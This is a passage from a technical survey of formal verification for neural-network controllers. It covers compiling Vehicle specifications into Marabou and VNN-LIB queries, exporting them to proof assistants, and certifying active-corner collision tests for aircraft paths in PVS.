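steers v  =  -1.25 < net (scale v) ! 0 + 2 * (v ! 0) - v ! 1 < 1.25

@property
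safe = forall v . onRoad v => steers v
```

The operator `!` looks up an entry of a tensor, so `v ! 0` is the current reading and `v ! 1` the previous one. The specification gives the network only a name and a type.

The compiler first reads the network's input and output types from the ONNX file and checks them against the declaration. Tensor sizes are part of the types, so `v ! 2` would be an error at this stage.

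Next it removes the functions by replacing each call with its definition, and it replaces the tensor v with its two entries, a and b:

for all a and b between −3.25 and 3.25, −1.25 < net[(a + 4)/8, (b + 4)/8] + 2a − b < 1.25.

Because verifiers search for violations, the compiler negates a "for all" property. The car's property becomes a search for values of a and b, within their allowed ranges, that make the middle expression at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. A property that nests "for all" and "there exists" inside each other can't be written as such a search, so the compiler rejects it and explains where the problem arose, which is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

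Conditionals go next. The car has none, but suppose a specification contained

(if c then t else t + 2) ≥ 8.

The compiler moves the comparison inside the conditional to get "if c then t ≥ 8 else t + 2 ≥ 8", which it rewrites as "c implies t ≥ 8, and not-c implies t + 2 ≥ 8". It then rearranges the formula so that every "or" is at the outermost level and makes a separate query from each alternative. For the car, this produces one query for outputs that are too low and another for outputs that are too high.

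At this point the formula still treats the network as a function, while a verifier works with variables for its inputs and outputs. The compiler replaces the call with a new variable y0 and records what went in: x0 = (a + 4)/8 and x1 = (b + 4)/8. Finally it removes a and b, which mean nothing to Marabou. Solving the two equations gives a = 8x0 − 4 and b = 8x1 − 4, so 2a − b is 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. Both queries contain the bounds

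0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625.

One query adds y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≤ 2.75 and the other adds y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≥ 5.25. If Marabou returns "unsat" for both, the network satisfies the original condition. If it finds a solution, Vehicle converts the values back to their original units, so that x0 = 0.75 becomes a sensor reading of 2 metres.

Solutions that the compiler adds by mistake cause at worst a false alarm, as with any over-approximation, but losing a solution is dangerous because Marabou may then return "unsat" for an easier problem than the one the user specified.

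### Eliminating the user's variables

Removing a and b is the hardest part of the compiler. The 2022 version supported only direct substitution and rejected even an input of the form v + 2. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a much more general algorithm. In the paper's example, a network's inputs are x0 = a₀ + a₁ and x1 = a₀ − a₁, with both a₀ and a₁ positive. The compiler must solve for a₀ = (x0 + x1)/2 and a₁ = (x0 − x1)/2, then restate the two conditions in terms of x0 and x1.

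Ordinary SMT solvers, which check general logical formulas, don't need this step, because their queries can declare a₀ and a₁ as extra variables. VNN-LIB allows only variables that belong to a network, since many verifiers work by propagating bounds from the network's inputs to its outputs.

Solving for each variable separately is too slow for images. Standard elimination takes time cubic in the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The algorithm first tries to solve for a whole tensor with one equation. If that fails, it tries the tensor's rows, and then its entries. Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten properties of ACAS Xu into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity specifications, compilation time grew linearly with the number of inputs between 100 and 6,000. When they forced the compiler to work entry by entry, robustness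 specifications became impractical even for fairly small networks.

The compiler also merges repeated calls to the network when the constraints force their inputs to be equal. For example, the specification "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" calls the network f twice, and a naive translation would make the verifier reason about two copies of it. The compiler also merges f(u) and f(v) if the user stated elsewhere that u = v.

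Vehicle's compiler relies on an equation solver, and if that solver is linear, the compiler can't invert an input such as a². Vehicle also can't extend the set of constraints that Marabou supports. It mainly makes the supported properties easier to write and read.

### The network as a black box

After verification, Vehicle exports the specification to the proof assistant in its original terms. The Agda file defines the scaling and the conditions in metres, and declares the network as a postulate, a name with a type but no definition. It then states `safe` as a theorem. Its proof is a macro, a small program that runs when Agda checks the file and calls Vehicle to check whether Marabou has verified the property.

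When Agda rechecks a proof, Vehicle looks up Marabou's result in a stored record instead of running Marabou again. Rerunning it each time would be too slow, because Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, and in 2022 Marabou took about 20 seconds on the car's two queries. The record includes a hash of the network file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. If someone retrains the network, the hashes no longer match, and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new network.

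With this arrangement, a larger network does not make the Agda proof more work. The 2022 controller had over 20,000 nodes, about a thousand times more than the networks in the Coq formalisations of the time. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant by 2025 still had only a few hundred neurons. But the task does not need a large network. A single linear neuron that computes r − 2s satisfies the car's condition exactly, and Daggitt and colleagues described the network as "complete overkill". So although the example is good evidence that a large network file can be used in an Agda proof, it is weak evidence about hard control problems.

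This approach enlarges the trusted base, because Agda checks neither the network nor Marabou's reasoning. The final theorem depends on Marabou, its reader for ONNX files, Vehicle's compiler and the stored record. If a bug made the exporter write x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8, the proof assistant would still accept the file, but the file's lemma would describe the network at the wrong inputs.

A false lemma of this kind need not cause a contradiction that would alert the user. The network is only a name in Agda, so the lemma is consistent as long as some function satisfies it, and the function r − 2s does. Any theorem proved from the lemma in Agda would be true of that function but might be false of the network in the car.

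Another, simpler flaw in the 2022 version was that Vehicle would not detect a careless or malicious user's edits to the statement of `safe` in the generated file. Vehicle also stored a fingerprint of that file, but it could not locate the file to check it because an Agda macro cannot determine which file it is running from.

Treating the network as a black box also rules out theorems about its interior. Aleksandrov and Völlinger hoped to prove facts about a network's gradient, and Vehicle's exported file contains nothing that would support such proofs. In 2026 the Vehicle team responded to this kind of objection by saying they knew of no practical control problem that needs such reasoning. That seems fair for controllers like the car's, where the system proof uses only a bound on the output.

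### Four proof assistants and a dosing device

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. It deals with cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Automatic tools for these systems compute which states the network and its surroundings can reach together, but rarely for more than a few hundred time steps. An induction in a proof assistant covers all future time. Earlier work with KeYmaera X also achieved this, but it joined the network proof to the system proof by hand.

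The method is the same as in the car example. The user finds a property ψ such that every function with ψ keeps the system safe, proves that implication in the proof assistant, and uses a verifier to prove that the network has ψ.

Vehicle has a single type for "true" and "false", which makes exporting them difficult because Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans, which a program can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. The test in an "if" has to be a Boolean. A statement about all inputs of an unknown network has to be a proposition, since nothing inside the prover can compute it. A function such as "not" may be used in both ways in the same file. The compiler's type checker works out which type each use requires, and the exporter then writes two versions of the function. Machine learning users therefore don't have to learn the distinction.

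| Proof assistant | How the network appears | New library code, in lines | Exporter code, in lines | Consults the stored record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | postulate | 396 | 772 | yes |
| Rocq | parameter with axioms | 1,158 | 720 | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | assumption in a locale | 178 | 981 | no |
| Imandra | opaque function with axioms | 1,739 | 862 | no |

Adding a proof assistant to Vehicle takes little code compared with the roughly 60,000 lines of Haskell that link it to training libraries and verifiers. Isabelle needed the least new library code because it already had tensors. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so the exporter uses rationals instead, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety theorem in all four systems.

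The last column of the table affects assurance. Neither Isabelle nor Imandra compares the network file with the one that Marabou verified, so both still accept the theorem after someone retrains the network. However, Isabelle has the advantage of keeping the unproved claim visible as an assumption in a locale, which is a named set of assumptions. Theorems proved inside the locale hold for any network that meets its assumptions, and a later proof could discharge the claim.

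The main case study is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) chooses each dose. The theorem, proved in Rocq, is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. A standard model of absorption and elimination gives the concentration at time t after a dose D:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

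Here kₐ and kₑ are the patient's absorption and elimination rates and V is the blood volume. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The proof assumes that the gap between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. When a new dose arrives, the contributions of all earlier doses are no longer rising, so the total afterwards can't exceed the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's own peak. ψ therefore requires this sum to be at most the limit for every permitted input, and induction on the number of doses completes the proof. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. It relies on MathComp Analysis, a large real analysis library, and Agda has no comparable library.

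Marabou can't handle exponentials, so the specification replaces them with rational bounds. In the exported example, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the limit is 30. At the peak, one exponential is then at most 0.4150 and the other is at least 0.3227, so ψ becomes roughly "concentration + 0.0415 × dose ≤ 30", which is linear. Rocq proves the bounds with an interval arithmetic library.

Daggitt and colleagues also adapted the specification because Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities, and the negation of "at most 30" is "more than 30", which is strict. Up to a concentration of 29.7, the exported version requires the sum to be strictly below 30. A concentration of exactly 30 can't meet that bound, so between 29.7 and 30 the exported version requires only that the dose be below 0.001. At 30 this still permits a tiny dose, which could raise the peak to about 30.00004. The adapted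 properties therefore don't quite imply the condition in the Rocq theorem, which allows no excess. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge the adaptation and state that the original properties suffice for the theorem. The excess is medically irrelevant, but a single specification is supposed to prevent this kind of mismatch.

The team used Vehicle's loss function to train a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on simulated data, and Marabou verified the network. The Rocq argument holds for any positive, unequal values of kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou's queries use specific values, so a patient with different rates needs another run. The property also sets only an upper limit on doses, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

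### What a VNN-LIB query means

Vehicle's current algorithm produces queries in VNN-LIB 2.0, the version that Roy and colleagues formalised in Agda. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input tensor and one output tensor, so it could not directly express many properties, such as monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs at two inputs. Users worked around this by merging ONNX files before verification, so the verifier checked a different file from the one deployed. A version 2.0 query can declare several networks, each with named inputs and outputs, and can mark two declarations as the same model so that a verifier can reuse bounds between them.

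Each declaration also states a numeric type. For the toy network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the search for an output of at least 3/2 looks like this, apart from a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  x real [1])
  (declare-output y real [1]))
(assert (>= y[0] 1.5))
```

With the type `real`, the correct answer is "unsat". With `float32` in both places, it is "sat" because of the rounding error at x = 16,777,218. Version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which of these they meant, so two verifiers could return different answers and both be correct.

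Roy and colleagues treat `real` as explicit permission to ignore rounding. Many verifiers work with exact numbers, and rather than declare them non-compliant, Roy and colleagues chose to make the simplification visible in the query. Formally, they replace the numeric types in the interface that describes a model format with the real numbers, and replace the function each model computes with an exact counterpart. The rest of the semantics stays the same. The type rules forbid mixing numeric types, so a query can't compare a 32-bit number with a 16-bit one.

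The semantics is short. It runs the models on given input values to compute every output variable, then evaluates the assertions. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true. Because the models determine the outputs, a verifier cannot choose them, and a counterexample in version 2.0 consists of inputs alone. This removes the ambiguity that caused the mismatched outputs in the 2025 competition.

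Agda checks that these definitions fit together. It rejects a function that leaves a case undefined, a gap that a reader might overlook on paper. This check doesn't show whether the definitions are the ones the community wanted, and it doesn't cover the software that verifiers will use in practice. The announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, lists parsing libraries in C++, Python and Julia as well as the Agda one. Roy and colleagues describe the C++ parser and type checker as compliant with the standard but present no proof of this.

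### Which parts of the compiler have proofs

The published claims about Vehicle's own correctness are not entirely consistent. In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues reported defining formal semantics for Vehicle's core language and for two of its targets, verifier queries and loss functions. They also reported proving in Agda that compilation to both targets is sound, and that the query and the loss function express the same property "in some general sense". They had not formalised the export to proof assistants.

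The project describes that Agda development more narrowly, as covering a core subset called MiniVehicle. The subset includes functions, linear expressions, Boolean constraints and conditionals, but the description lists quantifiers and uninterpreted functions as missing. The car's specification needs both. An uninterpreted function is one known only by its name and type, which is how Vehicle treats a network. The description may be out of date, so it doesn't refute the 2025 claim, but anyone relying on the proof would need to check which language it covers.

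Daggitt and colleagues argue on paper that the newer algorithm, which eliminates the user's variables, is correct. Almost every step rewrites one part of the formula without affecting the rest, so each of these steps can be checked separately. The exception moves the equations for a network's inputs elsewhere in the formula, which is safe because each equation constrains only a newly created variable. They leave a machine-checked proof to future work. It would need a semantics for both the source and target languages of the translation, and VNN-LIB 2.0 now supplies one for the target.

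The export to proof assistants also has only a paper proof, which covers only the pass that separates Booleans from propositions and assumes that the type checker and two other parts of the compiler are correct. The code that writes the final Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra text has no proof. The 2026 paper defines the Boolean version of "implies" as "or", which gives the wrong answer when both sides are false. This is presumably a misprint and not a compiler bug, but a soundness proof using that definition would have failed in a proof assistant.

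Even a complete Agda proof would concern a model of the compiler, since the compiler that users run is a separate Haskell program. For a small specification, a user could instead prove the link between the queries and the original condition directly. For the car, this link between the two queries and the condition in metres is a statement of linear arithmetic that holds for every network. The user could prove it in Rocq in a few lines by substituting (a + 4)/8 and (b + 4)/8 for the inputs and calling lra. That property would then no longer depend on the compiler, but it would still depend on Marabou's two "unsat" answers, which need their own certificates.

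## Certifying a translation of collision-avoidance geometry in PVS

Vehicle's car example used a condition on one steering decision at a time, which an induction in the proof assistant extended to the whole drive. In aircraft collision avoidance, however, whether "climb" is good advice depends on the entire path that follows. The natural definition of safety is that no point on the path brings the aircraft into collision with the obstacle. This definition quantifies over the points of the path, but a network verifier has no variable for such a point, so the definition must first be translated into a test that uses only the obstacle's position. For rectangular aircraft outlines, a Python program now does this translation and writes a proof with each test for PVS to check.

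### Safe regions for collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems picks its advisories from a large table computed in advance. The table can be too big for the computers on board, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked such networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified system of their own. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to orders to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more. A near mid-air collision is defined as an intruder inside a cylinder around the aircraft that extends 500 feet outwards and 100 feet up and down.

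Seen from the side, the cylinder is a rectangle. An aircraft that obeys a climb advisory accelerates upwards until it reaches the required rate and then climbs steadily, so the rectangle moves along a parabola and then a straight line. The safe region of an advisory contains the intruder positions that the moving rectangle never touches. Julian and colleagues used a less strict condition, called safeable. An advisory is safeable if, one time step later, the system can still use its strongest reversal or strongest reinforcement to prevent a collision. A network fails the check if it gives an unsafeable advisory when another advisory was safeable.

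This failure condition requires an input for which some other advisory's path is free of collision at every point, so it nests quantifiers like the properties that Vehicle's compiler rejects. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues had already derived quantifier-free formulas for the regions and proved them in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with physical motion. This took hundreds of hours of manual work.

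The formulas still couldn't be given directly to the verifier, Reluplex (a predecessor of Marabou), because their boundaries are parabolas and Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced each curve with line segments that slightly enlarge the unsafe region. They grouped climb rates into bands of 2 feet per second and used the worst rate in each band. The networks also receive no closing speed, so the check had to assume the slowest possible one, which makes the rectangle infinitely wide. This produced 42,032 queries for nine networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples in 11 hours.

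In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict", and some of these were dangerous, with a collision seconds away. Many others are less alarming because they occur where the regions unsafeable for climbing and for descending meet at a single point, and the network would have to switch advisories exactly there. Julian and colleagues concede that no network will do this everywhere, and they proposed a weaker property that excludes positions where only one advisory is safeable. They also tested whether the line segments caused the counterexamples, using segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long that either enlarged or shrank the unsafe region. Every variant in this test produced 1,476 counterexamples.

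New manoeuvres need new formulas, and in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* Adler and Jeannin derived the safe region for a drone that turns and then flies straight, partly so that others could check networks against it. They proved in KeYmaera X that the quantified definition of the region fits the drone's motion. They had a geometric argument for the step from that definition to the quantifier-free formula, but a formal proof was still in progress. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer later found a more general way to combine such proofs with network verifiers.

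### Following two corners

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automates the step that Adler and Jeannin argued by hand. Its active corner method takes a path and a convex polygon that moves along it without rotating, and returns a quantifier-free test for collision with a point obstacle.

Take a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high whose centre moves along y = x². It hits an obstacle at (a, b) if and only if

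there exists x such that −2 ≤ a − x ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ b − x² ≤ 1.

To eliminate x, follow the corners. Each corner traces a shifted copy of the parabola:

| Corner | Track |
|---|---|
| top left | y = (x + 2)² + 1 |
| top right | y = (x − 2)² + 1 |
| bottom left | y = (x + 2)² − 1 |
| bottom right | y = (x − 2)² − 1 |

While the rectangle climbs, its top-left and bottom-right corners trace the edges of the strip it sweeps, and the other two corners stay inside. While it descends, the top-right and bottom-left corners trace the edges. Kheterpal and colleagues call the corners that trace the edges the active corners. The active corners change at what they call transition points, where the path runs parallel to a side of the polygon. For this rectangle, the only transition point is at x = 0, the bottom of the parabola.

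An obstacle inside the strip lies above one active corner's track and below the other's. Its height minus the height of one track is then positive or zero, and its height minus the height of the other is negative or zero, so the product of the two differences is at most 0. This gives a test with one line for each pair of corners and a third line for the rectangle at the transition point:

```
   (b - (a+2)^2 - 1) * (b - (a-2)^2 + 1) <= 0
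or (b - (a-2)^2 - 1) * (b - (a+2)^2 + 1) <= 0
or (-2 <= a <= 2  and  -1 <= b <= 1)
```

For the obstacle (3, 4), the first product is (−22) × 4 = −88, so the test reports a collision. The rectangle does hit this obstacle, for example when its centre is at (2, 4). For (5, 3), both products, (−47) × (−5) and (−7) × (−45), are positive, and the point is outside the box in the third line. The rectangle passes this obstacle safely.

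The obstacle (0, −0.5) shows why the third line is needed. Both products equal (−5.5) × (−3.5) = 19.25, so the corner tracks alone would classify the obstacle as safe. But when the centre is at (0, 0), the rectangle extends from −2 to 2 in width and from −1 to 1 in height, so it contains the obstacle. The two bottom corners pass to the left and right of the obstacle, and their tracks curve upwards and cross well above it. Only the check at the transition point detects the collision. The corner tracks miss an area that Kheterpal and colleagues call the notch.

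General algorithms for removing quantifiers also exist, but their running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. In the 2022 comparison, Mathematica's implementation took 2,381 seconds on a turning drone with all numbers fixed and returned a wrong answer, while the active corner method took 0.48 seconds. With symbols in place of the numbers, the active corner method took 45 seconds, and Mathematica had not finished after eight hours. On an ACAS X climb, where the path consists of polynomials, both took about a second or less, and Mathematica was faster when the numbers were fixed. The method is therefore most useful for paths with circular arcs and offers little benefit for a simple parabola.

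### The proof by shifted polygons

The 2022 paper proves the method correct by geometry. For a stretch of the path on which the active corners stay the same, the proof rotates the picture until one of them is directly above the other. For a regular polygon, the path's slope then stays between −m and m, where m is the slope of the sides next to the active corners. Let h be the height of the upper corner above the centre.

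Now take a point inside the polygon, at a horizontal distance d from its centre. The polygon gets narrower towards its left and right ends, so the point's height differs from the centre's by at most h − md. Slide the polygon along the path until its centre is directly above or below the point. Because the slope is at most m, the centre rises or falls by at most md. The point's height therefore differs from the new centre's by at most

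(h − md) + md = h,

which puts the point between the two active corners of the shifted polygon. So the product in the test is at most 0.

Near the end of a stretch, the polygon might have to slide past the endpoint. Kheterpal and colleagues show that points where this happens lie inside the polygon when it is at the endpoint, so the extra check catches them. They also prove the converse. If the corner test reports a collision, the obstacle lies on the line between the active corners of some polygon on the path, and that line is inside the polygon.

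The argument is easy to follow with a drawing but hard to formalize in a proof assistant. A formal version has to define a rotated path, the slope of a side and the interior of an arbitrary polygon, and prove lemmas about all of them. It also has to cover the cases that the paper leaves to a remark. The written proof assumes that the two slope bounds are m and −m, which fails for the 4-by-2 rectangle because its sides have slopes 1/2 and −2 after the rotation. The paper treats less regular shapes in an extension of only a few sentences.

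### PVS and its libraries

PVS, the Prototype Verification System, comes from SRI International. NASA describes its language as a strongly typed higher-order logic, in which statements can quantify over functions, such as the path of an aircraft, as well as numbers.

A type in PVS can carry a condition, such as "real number other than zero". Division requires a divisor of this type, so 1/(x − 1) is well typed only if x − 1 is not zero. Checking such conditions can require nontrivial mathematics, so PVS turns each one it cannot settle into a proof obligation called a type correctness condition. In the collision proofs, typical conditions are that the path is differentiable on a stretch, or that a stretch contains more than one point. Many are trivial, but a proof is complete only when all of its type correctness conditions have been proved.

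PVS loads a standard library, the Prelude, every time it starts. According to SRI International's *PVS Manuals* page, most libraries that research groups wrote over the years are now part of either the Prelude or NASA's library, NASALib, because both are fully maintained. NASA counts 62 top-level libraries in NASALib, with about 38,000 proved formulas on topics from real analysis to air traffic conflict detection. NASALib also includes an embedding of differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X.

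Users normally prove a theorem in PVS by typing commands and watching the remaining goal change. ProofLite, one of NASA's additions, lets them store the commands as a script in the same file as the theorem. The command-line program `proveit` then checks the whole file without user input. Scripts are plain text, so another program can write them.

### Edge inequalities in place of pictures

The first attempt in PVS, *Towards a Formalization of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal and Jeannin, 2022), covered a square on a straight line. It dropped the rotation and the shifted polygon and described the square by four inequalities, one for each edge. It then combined the inequalities of the two edges that meet at each active corner. The proof used no geometry library.

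The 2026 work extends this to curved paths. Let f be the path, and consider a stretch where f climbs, so that f′ ≥ 0. An obstacle (a, b) inside the 4-by-2 rectangle centred at (x, f(x)) satisfies

```
top edge:      b <= f(x) + 1
bottom edge:   b >= f(x) - 1
left edge:     x <= a + 2
right edge:    a - 2 <= x
```

The top and left edges meet at the top-left corner, which is active. By the left edge, x is at most a + 2. Since f is climbing, f(x) ≤ f(a + 2), and the top edge then gives

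b ≤ f(x) + 1 ≤ f(a + 2) + 1.

This places the obstacle on or below the top-left corner's track. The bottom and right edges meet at the other active corner. By the right edge, a − 2 is at most x, so f(a − 2) ≤ f(x), and the bottom edge gives

b ≥ f(x) − 1 ≥ f(a − 2) − 1.

So the obstacle is on or above the bottom-right corner's track. One difference is then at most 0 and the other at least 0, which makes the test report a collision. The same argument works on a descending stretch with the left and right edges swapped.

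The only calculus in the proof is the step from "f′ ≥ 0" to "f(u) ≤ f(v) whenever u ≤ v". The mean value theorem justifies this step, since it gives f(v) − f(u) = f′(c)(v − u) for some c between u and v. The proof uses the theorem twice, once for each corner. The rest is linear arithmetic, which PVS's `assert` command handles automatically with the decision procedures that users have to trust.

Algebra is also easy to get wrong on paper. For a diamond moving along a straight line, Kheterpal and Jeannin printed a conclusion that fails on steep descents. Suppose the path is y = −2x and the diamond's corners are 1 unit from its centre. The obstacle (0.9, 0) is inside the diamond centred at the origin but satisfies neither of the two printed alternatives. The PVS version in the same paper multiplies the differences instead of specifying which one is positive, and gives the right answer for this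 obstacle.

### An obstacle below both tracks

The argument for the stretch where f is increasing has a gap. For y = x², that stretch is x ≥ 0, and the proof compares f(a − 2) with f(x), but nothing ensures that a − 2 ≥ 0. If a − 2 is negative, the proof is using a part of the parabola where f is decreasing.

Because of this gap, the test misses real collisions. For example, an obstacle at (0, 1.5) is inside the rectangle centred at (1, 1), which spans −1 to 3 horizontally and 0 to 2 vertically. But both products in the test are (−3.5) × (−1.5) = 5.25, and the box at the transition point reaches only to height 1, below the obstacle. All three lines of the test therefore fail, and the test classifies the obstacle as safe. The proof fails at the same place because it needs f(−2) ≤ f(1), but f(−2) = 4 and f(1) = 1.

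The repair, called clipping in the 2022 paper, makes the path constant outside the stretch under consideration. For the climbing stretch, clipping replaces f with a function that equals 0 for x < 0 and x² for x ≥ 0. This function never descends, so both steps of the proof hold. For the obstacle (0, 1.5), the second factor becomes 1.5 − 0 + 1 = 2.5, the product is −3.5 × 2.5 = −8.75, and the test detects the collision.

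Kheterpal and colleagues originally introduced clipping to stop one formula of a piecewise path from affecting obstacles next to a different piece. When they tried to prove the method in PVS without clipping, they found that a single smooth parabola needs it too. The cases they could not prove corresponded to obstacles like (0, 1.5), which lie inside the swept area but below both tracks. The three-line test given earlier comes from the 2026 paper's overview and omits clipping, but the lemmas that PVS checks include it.

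The geometric proof could not have exposed the problem. After its rotation, the active corners are directly above and below the centre, so the proof uses the path only at the obstacle's own horizontal position. In ordinary coordinates, the corners are 2 units to either side, and the test may evaluate the path beyond the end of the stretch. Because the rotation is invertible, the reasoning about shapes carries over, but "above the track" is a different condition in the rotated coordinates than in the original ones. Kheterpal and colleagues had concluded from the invertibility that the proof carries over.

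Clipping also affects the notch, because the clipped track of the bottom-right corner runs flat along y = −1 to the left of x = 2. The point (0, −0.5) is now above that track, so the corner test alone detects the collision there. The full 2022 formula has further conditions that limit each corner test to its own stretch. These exclude (0, −0.5), so the full formula still relies on the check at the transition point.

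### A theorem and a script for every path

The 2022 Python program could still contain bugs that a proof on paper would not reveal. To guard against them, *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance*, by Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, extends the program to also write a certificate, which is a PVS file containing theorems about the program's output and ProofLite scripts that prove them. The method itself remains in Python because finding the transition points requires differentiating the path and solving equations, which is easy with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, but laborious in PVS.

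The user supplies a path, the range of x and a polygon. SymPy finds the transition points and the bounds on the derivative between them. The program then writes one lemma for each stretch. For the climbing half of the parabola, the lemma reads roughly as follows:

Let g be any function, let f be g clipped at 0, and let (a, b) be any point. If f′(x) ≥ 0 for all x ≥ 0, and (a, b) lies inside the rectangle centred at (x, f(x)) for some x ≥ 0, then the test reports a collision.

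This lemma holds for any path that climbs from 0 onwards, not only the parabola. A final theorem, the unifying lemma, applies the lemmas to the actual path by splitting the range of x at the transition points and choosing the right lemma for each part. It uses the PVS command `deriv` to show that the derivative of x² has the required sign.

The proof scripts come from a small set of templates. Kheterpal and colleagues first proved an example by hand in PVS, removed unnecessary commands, and replaced the parts specific to the example with placeholders. One template splits the proof into cases to handle the clipping, then applies a version of the mean value theorem to a given function, the endpoints of the interval, the bound on the derivative, and the two points to compare, such as a − 2 and x. Python replaces the placeholders with the actual terms as text.

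Kheterpal and colleagues describe Python and SymPy as "almost" untrusted oracles, meaning that PVS checks what they compute. Suppose SymPy put the transition point at x = 1 instead of 0. The certificate would then need f′ ≤ 0 up to x = 1, but f′(x) = 2x is positive at 0.5, so the proof would fail and leave the user without a certificate. Such an error cannot lead PVS to accept a false theorem.

An error in the Python program could still lead to a true theorem about the wrong geometry, because the program generates the statement as well as the proof. If it used a width of 2 instead of 4 for the rectangle, it could generate a consistent certificate for the narrower rectangle, and PVS would accept it. Somebody has to read the unifying lemma and check that it describes the intended path and rectangle, and that its test is the one the aircraft software or the network check will use. This is easier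 than checking the Python program because the statement is much shorter, but the trusted base still includes the statement and PVS itself.

### Ten paths and a flight plan

Kheterpal and colleagues report ten examples, run on a laptop:

| Path | Examples | Goals to prove | Checking time in PVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| one straight line | 2 | 31 and 34 | 8 and 10 s |
| one parabola | 2 | 42 each | 30 and 33 s |
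| parabola, then line | 3 | 48 each | 27 to 41 s |
| line, parabola, line | 1 | 55 | 46 s |
| parabola, line, parabola, line | 2 | 62 each | 65 s each |

Python took less than a second to generate each certificate. Even a single straight line produces more than 30 goals, partly because each file includes its own copies of the mean value lemmas, which are due to move into NASALib, and partly because of the type correctness conditions. The times are acceptable for design work. They would be far too long in flight, but the aircraft would only evaluate the finished test, which takes a few multiplications.

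The automation's success can depend on how the user writes a formula. PVS verifies the certificate for a path containing x² + 2x + 1, but the proof of the unifying lemma fails if the user writes the formula as (x + 1)², because `deriv` works better on expanded polynomials. The examples include both forms, so one of the ten certificates is presumably incomplete. The failure doesn't certify an incorrect translation, but an engineer who has never used PVS would struggle to find the cause.

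The case study concerns two aircraft approaching to land. An optimiser had given each a list of timed waypoints, chosen to save fuel while keeping the aircraft apart. Kheterpal and colleagues computed the path of one aircraft relative to the other, which makes the second aircraft a stationary point, and joined the waypoints with straight lines. They put a cube with 1,000-foot sides around the first aircraft. If the cube's outline misses the point when viewed from above or from one side, the cube misses it in three dimensions, so the planar method is enough. This study needed some manual proof work.

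Kheterpal and colleagues rounded the coefficients of the path to integers "in degrees" to avoid trouble with floating-point numbers, and judged the change insignificant compared with the safety margins. But the margin is 500 feet, which is just over a thousandth of a degree of latitude. Unless the integers count a much finer unit, rounding could move the path by many times the margin. PVS checked the rounded path, but the claim that this path is close enough to the real one is unproved.

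### One direction, with fixed numbers

The PVS theorem proves only that the test reports a collision whenever the rectangle hits the obstacle, so if the test reports no collision, the obstacle is safe. The 2026 paper sometimes calls this an equivalence, but no certificate shows that every reported collision is real. A program that reported a collision for every obstacle would also satisfy the theorem. For the clipped parabola, the test in the printed lemma falsely reports a collision at (−100, 0), where the true path is about 10,000 units higher. The further conditions in the 2022 formula remove this false alarm, but only the paper proof supports them.

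False alarms are a nuisance in a warning system, but in a network check like the one in 2019 they can hide unsafe advisories. That check looks for inputs where the network's advisory is unsafeable and another advisory is safeable. If a false alarm makes the other advisory look unsafeable too, the search excludes that input, and the verifier may return "unsat" even though the network chose the dangerous option. A property that tests for points both inside and outside a region therefore needs both directions of the equivalence.

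The scripts handle only rectangles. The program can state the lemmas for any convex polygon, but there is no automatic proof yet for a hexagon, which the 2022 paper uses to approximate a circular safety zone. The polygon does not rotate, and its path must have finitely many transition points and be the graph of a function y = f(x), which rules out a full circle.

The certificates also need specific numbers for the polygon and the path, although the original Python method can work with symbols. This is a minor limitation for a flight plan but a serious one for a collision-avoidance network, because the path after "climb" depends on the current climb rate. That rate is a network input that varies continuously, and each certificate covers only one value of it. Julian and colleagues took the worst case in each of 100 bands of climb rates, but that step would also need proof, as would the replacement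 of parabolas by line segments. Kheterpal and colleagues list symbolic path parameters as future work.

### Networks in PVS

The 2026 certificates cover one step in translating the property that a neural network should satisfy. None of them involves a network, so they would all remain valid even if a network ignored every obstacle. A guarantee about a network would also need a verifier's result, as in 2019, or a model of the network in PVS.

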